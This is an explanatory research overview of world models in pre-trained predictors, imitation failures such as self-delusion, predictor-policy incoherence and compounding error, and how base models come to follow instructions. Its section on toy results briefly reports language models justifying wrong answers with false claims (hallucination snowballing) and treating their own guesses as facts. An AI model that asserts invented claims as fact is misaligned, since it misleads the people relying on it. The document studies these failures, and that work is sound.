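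What this network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force only roughly (about 0.9). With just the last two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999). The network given 100 positions made better predictions, which counts against the claim that the best predictor is the one that finds the underlying cause. A defender could reply that these simulations contained only undisturbed ellipses, which Kepler's description fully covers, and that encoding the force would improve predictions on messier data.

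Even when a model has a representation, it may not use it for a new task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models on small datasets that gave each board an arbitrary label, then checked whether different move orders leading to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a pre-trained transformer scored 0.703 and one without pre-training scored 0.708. The researchers suggest that the models recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves, and tend to treat boards with the same legal moves as the same board. Pre-training did help with more natural questions about the board. For example, it raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%.

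### From games to language

All of these models learned from moves, turns or coordinates, and the evidence from ordinary text is patchier. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that Llama 2's activations linearly encode geographic location and calendar time. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave chat models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when given two different sets of clues with the same implications, it accepted the same further statements only 21% of the time.

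Newer models still have gaps of this kind. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests forecasts in a simulated world of competing agents, describes current language models as "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators". Chat models have also had post-training, so these results can't isolate the effect of pre-training.

Web text is probably more like tournament Othello games than random ones, because people write with a purpose and leave out what their readers already know. There is far more web text than tournament data, but a model's picture of the world is still likely to be better in some areas than in others.

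### Is text too thin?

Some critics think no amount of text would be enough. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the link between words and what people use them to convey, which includes things outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give useful advice.

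Othello-GPT is a partial counterexample. It received only the names of squares, yet it learned to represent the board and used that representation to predict moves. But an Othello transcript records every event that affects the board, while the islanders' messages leave out most of what happens on the islands. Bender and Koller could also say that nothing connects the model's internal board to actual discs. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions show the model uses this representation to make predictions, but not that calling it a world model justifies broader claims about understanding.

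Comparing a language model to the octopus is also unfair because the octopus overhears only two people. Pre-training text comes from many millions, and plenty of them have written about bears and sticks. Recipes, repair manuals and lab reports describe what happens when people act on the world. A model can learn a lot from these about causes and effects, but only about those that someone thought worth writing down.

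Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, bases his objection on quantities of data. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through sight. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun puts the child's waking life at 16,000 hours and concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text." His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data. These systems predict an abstract summary of what comes next and discard unpredictable details.

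Counting raw bytes exaggerates the child's advantage. LeCun's figures imply that a child takes in about 1.7 megabytes a second, but most of what anyone sees in one second repeats what they saw the second before. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it is full of information about how objects behave, which writers rarely spell out. That seems a better argument than the byte count.

Current models also train on images and code. Images supply some of what text omits, so a model that needs them is not evidence that text is enough. Code resembles Othello in that the text largely determines what happens when the program runs. In *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) grant that recent models handle several kinds of data fluently, but consider them ungrounded because they don't act in a physical environment.

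Sensory data doesn't guarantee a sound world model either. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the start-up World Labs says that interactive video generators, including its own, produce "what a viewer would see, not what is". The cities they generate can look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through them, much as the taxi models gave excellent directions until a route required a detour. Training a model to predict video or text can give it a partial world model, but accurate predictions on familiar data don't show how much of the world it covers.

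## Why can an accurate predictor still act badly?

Even a perfect world model doesn't specify which outcomes are better. To act, a predictor also needs a goal and a rule for choosing actions. A developer can supply these by adding a planner, which uses the predictions to search for actions with good results. Alternatively, the model can do whatever it predicts a capable person would do next. Language models mostly act by this kind of imitation, because they pick each token from their prediction of how the text would continue. Imitation can lead to bad actions even when every prediction about people is correct.

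### AIXI: a predictor with a planner

AIXI is the purest form of the planning approach. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it as an agent that interacts with an unknown environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward.

AIXI gets its predictions from a modified version of Solomonoff's universal prior. Each program is a possible environment, shorter ones count for more, and AIXI drops any that contradict what has happened so far. The modification is that these programs take the agent's actions as inputs. AIXI therefore predicts how the environment would respond to each action, but it never predicts its own actions. It then gives each action a value:

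value of an action = Σ p(response | history, action) × (reward + value of the best next action)

The sum runs over every possible response. AIXI computes these values backwards from the last cycle of its lifetime, then takes the action with the highest value. Solomonoff's theory supplies only the p in this formula, and AIXI adds the reward and the choice of the best action.

Solomonoff's predictor has a guaranteed limit on its excess loss, and Hutter shows that no agent can have a guarantee nearly as good. In one of his examples, only one of many possible actions earns a reward. Suppose that action is typing a 20-bit password. A predictor that sees the owner type it once has learned everything it needs, but an agent with nobody to watch may need about a million attempts (2²⁰).

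In another example, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The agent can't know in advance which action leads where. If it ends up in hell, it can predict its rewards perfectly from then on but can't increase them.

These limits apply to every agent, not just to predictors. They arise because an agent's choices determine what it observes, whereas a predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts.

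*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats pre-training as a computationally feasible approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, to which developers following AIXI's design would add explicit planning and decision-making. But the report also cites theoretical work in which the predictor takes over most of AIXI's functions. It leaves open how far reinforcement learning already gives language models implicit planning and decision-making.

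### Observing an action and performing it

AIXI keeps its actions separate from its predictions, but a language model does not. Its own words and other people's are in the same text, and the network processes them in the same way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two boxes to show how this can lead to false conclusions. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

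A model trained on these records correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

Statisticians write p(outcome | a) for the probability of an outcome after observing action a. They write p(outcome | do(a)) for its probability when someone performs a regardless of the usual reasons for it. In the box game the two come apart:

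p(prize | the expert opens box 1) = 1

p(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The mistake comes from one factor in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. In the formula, θ is the hidden fact (here, where the prize is), o is the result of the action, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

observing: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

performing: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

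The extra factor, p(a | θ), is the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. The expert knew θ when choosing, so the expert's choice is good evidence about θ, but the model's own choice is no evidence about it. When the model keeps the factor for its own choices, Ortega and colleagues call the result a self-delusion.

Feedback doesn't always correct this error. In their second example, a player chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. This should cut the odds of machine 3 being the best, compared with any other machine, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But a model that treats its own choice as an expert's also multiplies the odds by 6 (0.6/0.1). So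 losing on machine 3 doubles the model's odds that machine 3 is the best, and winning multiplies them by 18.

In one of three sample runs, a model of this kind played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In another, it settled on a different wrong machine. When Ortega and colleagues removed the extra factor, the model ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

### Guessing like an expert

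*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before rises, sells before falls and always makes a profit. A model trained on the trades, without the trader's private information, learns that a profit follows every purchase and every sale. When the model makes its own trades, it buys or sells at random, predicts a profit every time and loses money on half of them.

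In one example, a language model is asked who wrote a research paper. It is unsure and guesses "Maxwell". It then continues a text that names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such text usually know who the author is. The model's next tokens are therefore likely to treat the guess as a fact.

A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the experts correctly. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and results would not solve the problem. How often each sequence occurs would still depend on what the experts knew.

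One proposed fix requires a live expert. The model makes a choice, and the expert, who can see the hidden fact, then reveals what the right choice would have been. Training raises the probability of the expert's choice, while the model's own choice stays in the history. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert, because once the model departs from what the recorded expert did, the record no longer shows what would have happened next.

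Douglas and colleagues record what happens when the model acts, then retrain it on those records, without using the expert. For the stock trader, half the trades in the new records would lose money.

One test of this uses a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the other five are random. The experts in the training games know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 moves. A small transformer trained on these games can learn only the ten fixed digits, but it still predicts that the lock will open once it has set the remaining switches, as the lock always did for the experts.

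The researchers measured this overconfidence as the KL divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18, but the success rate barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A network trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time, so nearly all the skill came from imitating experts. Retraining mostly made the model's estimate of its own chances realistic.

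### A card game that most winners play badly

A model can also mispredict its own future play. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which the player picks diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Picking diamonds every time always wins. Starting with hearts wins half the time, whatever the player picks afterwards. Starting with diamonds and picking hearts in a later round always loses.

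The training data come from players who pick at random. Half of them start with diamonds, and a quarter of those pick two more and win, which makes 1/8 of all games. The other half start with hearts, and half of those win, which makes 1/4 of all games. So a third of the winners started with diamonds and two thirds with hearts.

Developers can turn a predictor into a player by labeling each training game as won or lost, then setting the label to "won" when the model plays. (A prompt that introduces a text as an expert's correct solution works in a similar way.) The model then plays like a typical winner and starts with hearts two times in three. It would be certain to win if it started with diamonds, because it would then pick diamonds twice more, as every winner who started that way did. But its first choice is based on how random players fared after diamonds, and most of them lost. Douglas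 and colleagues call this mismatch "predictor-policy incoherence".

The model wins two-thirds of its games (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2). If developers keep only the games it wins, retrain it on those and repeat, its play improves each time:

| Player | Odds of starting with diamonds rather than hearts | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players | 1:1 | 3/8 |
| Model imitating the random winners | 1:2 | 2/3 |
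| After one round of retraining on its own wins | 1:1 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2:1 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4:1 | 9/10 |

Selecting only winning games multiplies the odds of opening with diamonds rather than hearts by the ratio of the two openings' chances of winning. Random players win 1/4 of the time after opening with diamonds and 1/2 of the time after opening with hearts, so the first selection halves the odds. After that, the player always follows diamonds with more diamonds, so opening with diamonds wins every time, while opening with hearts wins half the time. The odds then double with each round of retraining, and ten rounds would bring them to 512:1.

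Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy under certain conditions. The game must have a fixed starting point and a finite number of steps, states and actions, and the player must be able to see the current state. The only reward is a win or a loss at the end. The starting policy must give every action some probability in every state, and each new model must match the winning games exactly.

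The core of the proof is the rule for a game with a single move, where a is an action, π₀ the starting policy and πₖ the policy after k rounds:

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × p(win | a)ᵏ

As k grows, the actions with the highest chance of winning gradually replace all the others. For longer games, the proof works backwards from the last move.

Even if every action has some probability, a sequence of actions can be too rare to appear in the training data. If the card game had 30 rounds and a diamonds win required 30 diamonds, random players would produce one about once in a billion games. The theorem would still hold, but a developer with a million games would probably have no diamonds win to train on.

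The researchers also tried the procedure on noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, set the marker to "won" and had it play an opponent that moved at random. With a draw counted as half a win, the transformer scored 0.71 when it moved first. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83, well below what perfect play would score against that opponent. The measured incoherence didn't fall steadily, but the theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used a much more powerful loop of play and retraining.

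### Errors that carry a model off course

In the examples so far, the predictor predicted its training data perfectly. Real models also make ordinary mistakes, and when they act, one mistake can lead to others. A self-driving car that learned from good drivers may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. Good drivers rarely drive there, so the car has few examples of how to steer back.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much an imitator's mistakes can compound. Let ε be the probability of choosing the wrong action in a situation that the expert would encounter, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, one mistake ruins every remaining step. The loss then ranges from T steps for a mistake at the start to one for a mistake at the end, so the expected total is about ε × (T + … + 2 + 1), or roughly εT²/2. The paper's theorem gives an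 upper limit of εT², which is 100 lost steps for a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected loss would be εT, or 0.1 steps.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first imitates an expert's recorded demonstrations. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken, which gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The algorithm adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the learner on all the data, and repeats the process.

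DAgger limits the loss to roughly uεT, where ε is now the error rate in states the learner reaches itself and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately. When mistakes are easy to correct, u is small and the limit grows in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, as in Hutter's hell, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

The quadratic growth depends on assumptions that don't fit language models well. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitation with the same training loss that language models use. They assumed that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert exactly, and that the model uses the same weights at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the worst-case loss in performance from plain imitation then grows in proportion to T, not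 T². Without further assumptions, learning from a live expert can't improve on that.

The result holds because this loss, added up over a demonstration, measures how well the model predicts the whole demonstration. If the model's distribution over complete demonstrations is close to the expert's, few of its attempts can go off course at any point. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the model's performance relative to the expert did not get worse as tasks got longer. Experts who vary their behaviour are harder to imitate, and quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable for them.

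But no current network is likely to reproduce the distribution of web text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can build up again when the model can't fully represent its target. Even if some setting of the weights might stay close to the target over the whole text, next-token training can settle on a different one whose error grows with the text's length. Any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness. Rohatgi and colleagues list LeCun among those who have suspected that compounding error is a fundamental limitation.

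A larger network should reduce compounding error because it can represent its target more closely. Compounding error is therefore a weaker argument against pre-training than self-delusion, which would persist in a model of unlimited size.

### Would better text help?

Imitating the box expert or the stock trader misleads a model because the records leave out what they knew. If the records include that knowledge, the model predicts the same outcome whether it observes an action or takes it, and imitation works. A trader who writes "a supplier told me that orders have doubled" before buying teaches a model to look for such information. However, a language model can make up a supplier, and its invented reason then becomes false evidence, just as its guess did. Recorded reasons help most when they rest on information that the model can also obtain.

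*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests demonstrations that meet this condition. The expert in these demonstrations faces five variables, A to E, and doesn't know at first how they affect one another. It changes each variable in turn, observes the results, and then uses what it has found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. Everything it learns therefore appears in the record.

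In the training examples, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the model on systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The model had learned only by imitation, but it ran the experiments, found the new link and came close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy significantly better than rules based on correlations did. To do this, it had to run its own experiments during the test, because watching the variables was not enough.

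In a more complex task, the training examples fit right and wrong rules equally well, but adding explanations in ordinary language allowed agents to learn the right rule. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the language model Chinchilla, without any fine-tuning, could extend a strategy of experimentation to new cases, provided its prompt contained a few examples with explanations and reasoning.

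This is the best counterexample to the claim that a passive learner can't learn to act. Web text contains many records of people investigating something step by step, such as debugging threads and lab notebooks. It also contains a lot of text by people who already knew the answer and left out how they found it.

Clear feedback within the context can also help. In the slot-machine example, a loss doubled the odds that the chosen machine was the best, because the machines' payout rates were too similar for the loss to outweigh the false evidence from the choice itself. If the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, the choice would still multiply the odds by 6, but the loss would multiply them by 1/19. The odds would fall to about a third of their previous value, and the model would soon switch machines. An error message from a crashed program is clear feedback, but a reader's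 silence after a wrong answer is not.

Training on records of failure would make the model less overconfident. If half the traders in the training data were guessing and the other half always made a profit, buying would be followed by a profit 75% of the time. A model that bought at random would then predict a 75% chance of profit instead of 100%, but its actual chance would still be 50%. To predict that, the model would need some sign in the text that the trader is guessing.

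Skill labels have a similar effect in the card game. With one expert for every nine random players, 49% of winners would start with diamonds, up from 33%. A marker that identified the expert's games would let the model imitate the expert alone and play perfectly. Douglas and colleagues therefore expect models to act incoherently on tasks where developers can't direct them to imitate only competent people. Those presumably include tasks that nobody in the training data does well.

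### How far do the toy results carry over?

The mathematics applies to any predictor that meets the assumptions, but web text meets them only partly. It comes from both experts and people who are guessing, and only some of its answers include reasons, so the faults should be milder in a language model than in the stock trader. These examples don't show how much milder. Douglas and colleagues used small networks on simple games and name full-scale language models as a next step.

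Some behaviour of language models looks like self-delusion. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often got wrong. The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could reject most of the claims, but made them when continuing a text that already contained the wrong answer. Post-training had not removed the problem in either model.

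*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that errors already in the context lead a model to make more errors, even on simple repeated steps. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduces the effect, but asking it to check its work does not fully remove it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises this line of work as finding that the effect occurs regardless of model size but disappears when models reason in writing before they answer. That the effect occurs regardless of size fits the theory's prediction that scale alone won't fix such faults. The models could also simply be imitating text, since a text with several mistakes usually contains more.

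Douglas and colleagues suggest that post-training reduces both self-delusion and incoherence, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. But training a model on its own text is not enough. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output goes back into a web corpus, training on it will only confirm the model's delusions. The new records in the padlock experiment helped because they showed whether the lock had opened.

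## Can a pre-trained model follow instructions without further training?

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead wrote three more requests for stories, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. When they asked what a list named C was for in a piece of code, GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice answers, labelled A to D, and didn't choose one. Fortune (2022) reports that GPT-3, asked in English to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well write similar requests.

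These are quite reasonable predictions, because some web pages list ideas for stories and exam papers often print options after a question. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

### Guessing the kind of document

A prompt could come from many kinds of document, and a good predictor has to allow for all of them:

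p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(kind | prompt) × p(continuation | prompt, kind)

The sum runs over kinds of document. The network doesn't calculate it explicitly, but pre-training rewards predictions that agree with it. Suppose a prompt contains only a request for a story, and it is three times as likely to come from a list of requests as from a document where the story follows the request. The model will then usually write another request, even if it could write the story.

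Examples in the prompt change these odds. Suppose the prompt begins with three other requests, each followed by its answer, and each pair is ten times as likely to appear in a document of answered requests as in a list. The odds in favour of an answer then rise from 1:3 to 1,000:3. The model's weights stay the same, and the examples don't need to mention frogs or Greece.

Ouyang and colleagues tried to get GPT-3 to follow instructions by putting an opening text before users' requests. Two of them each spent an hour looking for a good text, and they kept the one that scored best. People clearly preferred GPT-3's answers with the opening text to those without it, but they preferred a tuned model's answers to both.

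### InstructGPT

That tuned model was InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI used around 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 to train a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning with that network's scores as the reward.

The contractors then compared models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given the opening text. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the opening text 71% of the time.

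Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues from this that the additional training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The small model's win over GPT-3 fits that reading, since a few tens of thousands of prompts can't have taught it more about the world than GPT-3 knew. It also shows how little a base model's knowledge helps a user who types a plain request.

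But a preference for one answer over another can reflect whether the output looks like an answer, whether it addresses the request, or whether it reliably meets every condition in the request. To address a request, the model must work out what it is about. Over 96% of InstructGPT's tuning data was in English, for example, yet it could often follow requests in other languages. It also often replied to them in English, so it had understood the request without doing quite what the user wanted.

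### A thousand examples, or three

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little tuning a pre-trained model needs to follow instructions. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA on 1,000 requests and answers, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and wrote or edited most of the others. The requests were varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

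Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. With a smaller LLaMA, Zhou and colleagues found that up to 16 times more examples from one source made no difference, while more varied requests and better answers helped.

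LIMA's perplexity on unseen Stack Exchange answers rose during fine-tuning even as its own answers improved. The researchers therefore had to choose the final version by looking at its output instead of its perplexity.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested base models without any tuning. They first took answers written by a tuned Llama 2 and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each point, given the same preceding text. The two models' choices matched on 77.7% of tokens, and the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences shrank later in the answer. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's choices already matched on "Chihuahua" and on most of the facts that followed.

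Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request. These contain a description of a helpful and responsible assistant, followed by three example requests with carefully styled answers. OpenAI's models graded the answers to 1,000 test requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Request in a simple template | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
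| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

These scores are impressive for untuned models, but clarity and engagement depend heavily on style, which is what the three examples demonstrate. Lin and colleagues think tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

The agreement between the two models' token choices is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a 200-token answer, the base model's first choice would still differ from the tuned model's at about 45 places. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

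### Do base models already match answers to requests?

Hewitt and colleagues then tested whether the necessary changes are simple. They fine-tuned base models on LIMA's answers without the requests, which can teach a model what good answers look like but not which answer goes with which request. An automated judge compared each resulting model with the same base model fine-tuned on both requests and answers, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of these comparisons after training on answers alone, and 2.4% with no tuning.

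Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the base model already knows which answer belongs to which request:

p(its own answer | request) > p(another request's answer | request)

A pre-trained model can rank a good response above a bad one and still hardly ever write it, because both probabilities can be tiny. Suppose the request is for a tiramisu recipe, and the model gives one particular recipe a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, an unrelated poem 10⁻⁷⁰ and a further list of requests 10⁻³⁰. The recipe is more likely than the poem, but far less likely than the list. Training on answers makes answer-like text more likely in general, and among such text the model already ranks the recipe highly.

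For randomly chosen pairs, the inequality held 80.4% of the time in the base Llama 2 and 77.4% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning, so tuning didn't improve the matching. The test is lenient, though, because the wrong answer is usually about a different subject, and a model can pass by matching topics without accounting for any detailed conditions.

The researchers then tried training data containing the wrong kind of answer for most requests. Llama 2 won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests after being tuned only to write poems from their titles, and 23.7% after being tuned only on school maths problems. When asked how US states got their names, these models gave ordinary answers rather than poems or calculations. But a model tuned on chess games answered nearly everything with a chess game and won only 2.1%.

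For their last experiment, they left Llama 2's weights unchanged and adjusted its output with three handwritten rules. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise tokens already used in the answer, and shift the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Those tokens include "I" and "should", which the rules make less likely because the base model tended to begin mistaken refusals with them. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one rule reduced this to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules refers to the content of a request, so the connection between request and answer must come from the base model.

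Llama 2's pre-training text might have included instruction data, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the tuning experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got similar results. Many newer base models, such as Olmo 3, would be a poorer test because their mid-training included such data. Even ordinary web text contains many answered requests, on sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, which supplied much of LIMA's data.

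This is good evidence that the ability to understand simple requests is already latent in a pre-trained model. But all these comparisons were against a small model tuned on about 1,000 examples, and the tuned model still did better in most of them.

### Doing exactly what was asked

Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of LIMA's answers by hand and found that 6 failed to meet the request. An early version of LIMA also had trouble with requests that specified the structure of the answer, such as a marketing plan with five named parts. Adding six examples with formatting requirements greatly improved how it handled these requests, and the improvement extended to kinds of document that weren't in the examples.

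Conversations showed a similar pattern. LIMA, tuned without dialogues, stopped following the user's instructions within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the tuning data, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Such a large improvement from so few examples suggests that the model mostly had the ability already. But even at a rate of one failure in 46 replies, about a fifth of ten-reply conversations would contain a failure if failures were independent, and 46 replies are too few to measure the rate well.

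URIAL had the same weakness. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it on MT-Bench, where each request has a follow-up. On first requests, base models with URIAL came fairly close to their developers' tuned versions, but only two matched them, both of which Lin and colleagues had also used. On the follow-ups, the base models did significantly worse, perhaps because URIAL's examples all end after one answer.

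Exact conditions are easier to measure. Many recent studies use IFEval, a set of requests with conditions that a program can check, such as length limits, required keywords and formatting rules (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, 2026). Researchers can score each condition separately or give credit only when an answer meets all of them. The second standard is much harder to meet. A model that meets each condition 90% of the time will meet three at once only 73% of the time, if its failures are independent. InstructGPT, an earlier model, also did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

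*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for selecting a small, high-quality part of an instruction dataset. The selected data helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as writing a set number of paragraphs. A model may learn the style of an answer from a few hundred examples but need many more to follow instructions like these.

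Practice with feedback works particularly well. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained both base models and already post-trained models using reinforcement learning with automatically checked conditions. The table gives their IFEval scores. The base models have no score from before this training because they lack the chat format the test uses.

| Model family | Post-trained, before this training | Base, after it | Post-trained, after it |
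| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 81.1 | 88.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7 | 70.4 | 74.5 |

In all three model families, a base model given only this training beat a model that had general post-training but not this training. Starting from the post-trained model instead of the base model added only one to four points. Most of what general post-training teaches therefore seems unnecessary for this narrow skill, but the base models still needed training on their own attempts.

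A high score on IFEval doesn't guarantee high scores on other tests of instruction following. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports that SPAR-8B-DPO, an 8-billion-weight Llama model tuned for instruction following, scored 82.4 on IFEval. It scored 53.6 on AgentIF, which uses long instructions of the kind developers write for AI agents, and 17.1 on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations. The three scales aren't equivalent, and MultiChallenge is meant to be hard even for leading models. Still, anyone judging by the IFEval score alone would greatly overestimate how well this model handles long conversations.

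Instructions can also conflict, for example when a user asks for something that the developer has forbidden. People resolve such conflicts in many different ways, so better prediction of web text doesn't settle which instruction should win, and somebody has to decide. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

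A prompt can include such a decision. On safety, Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 out of 5 with a simple template and 4.29 with URIAL, whose prompt says the assistant may refuse some requests. The developer's tuned version scored 5.00. Tuning on a few refusals doesn't make a model refuse reliably either. LIMA's tuning data included 13 refusals or partial refusals, but the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 test requests with malicious intent.

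### How much information does tuning add?

The superficial alignment hypothesis, as Zhou and colleagues stated it, is hard to test because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" are not exactly defined. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) took the hypothesis to imply that LIMA-style examples should be about as good as any others. It compared 1,000 of them with 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school maths or questions that require combining several facts, and the task-specific examples gave far better results. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argued that the earlier experiments show only that light methods work to some degree, not how much of tuning's effect is superficial.

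Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity:

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ using the model

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or small changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. The researchers use the model to compress the prompt and examples by arithmetic coding. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when it can use a pre-trained model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

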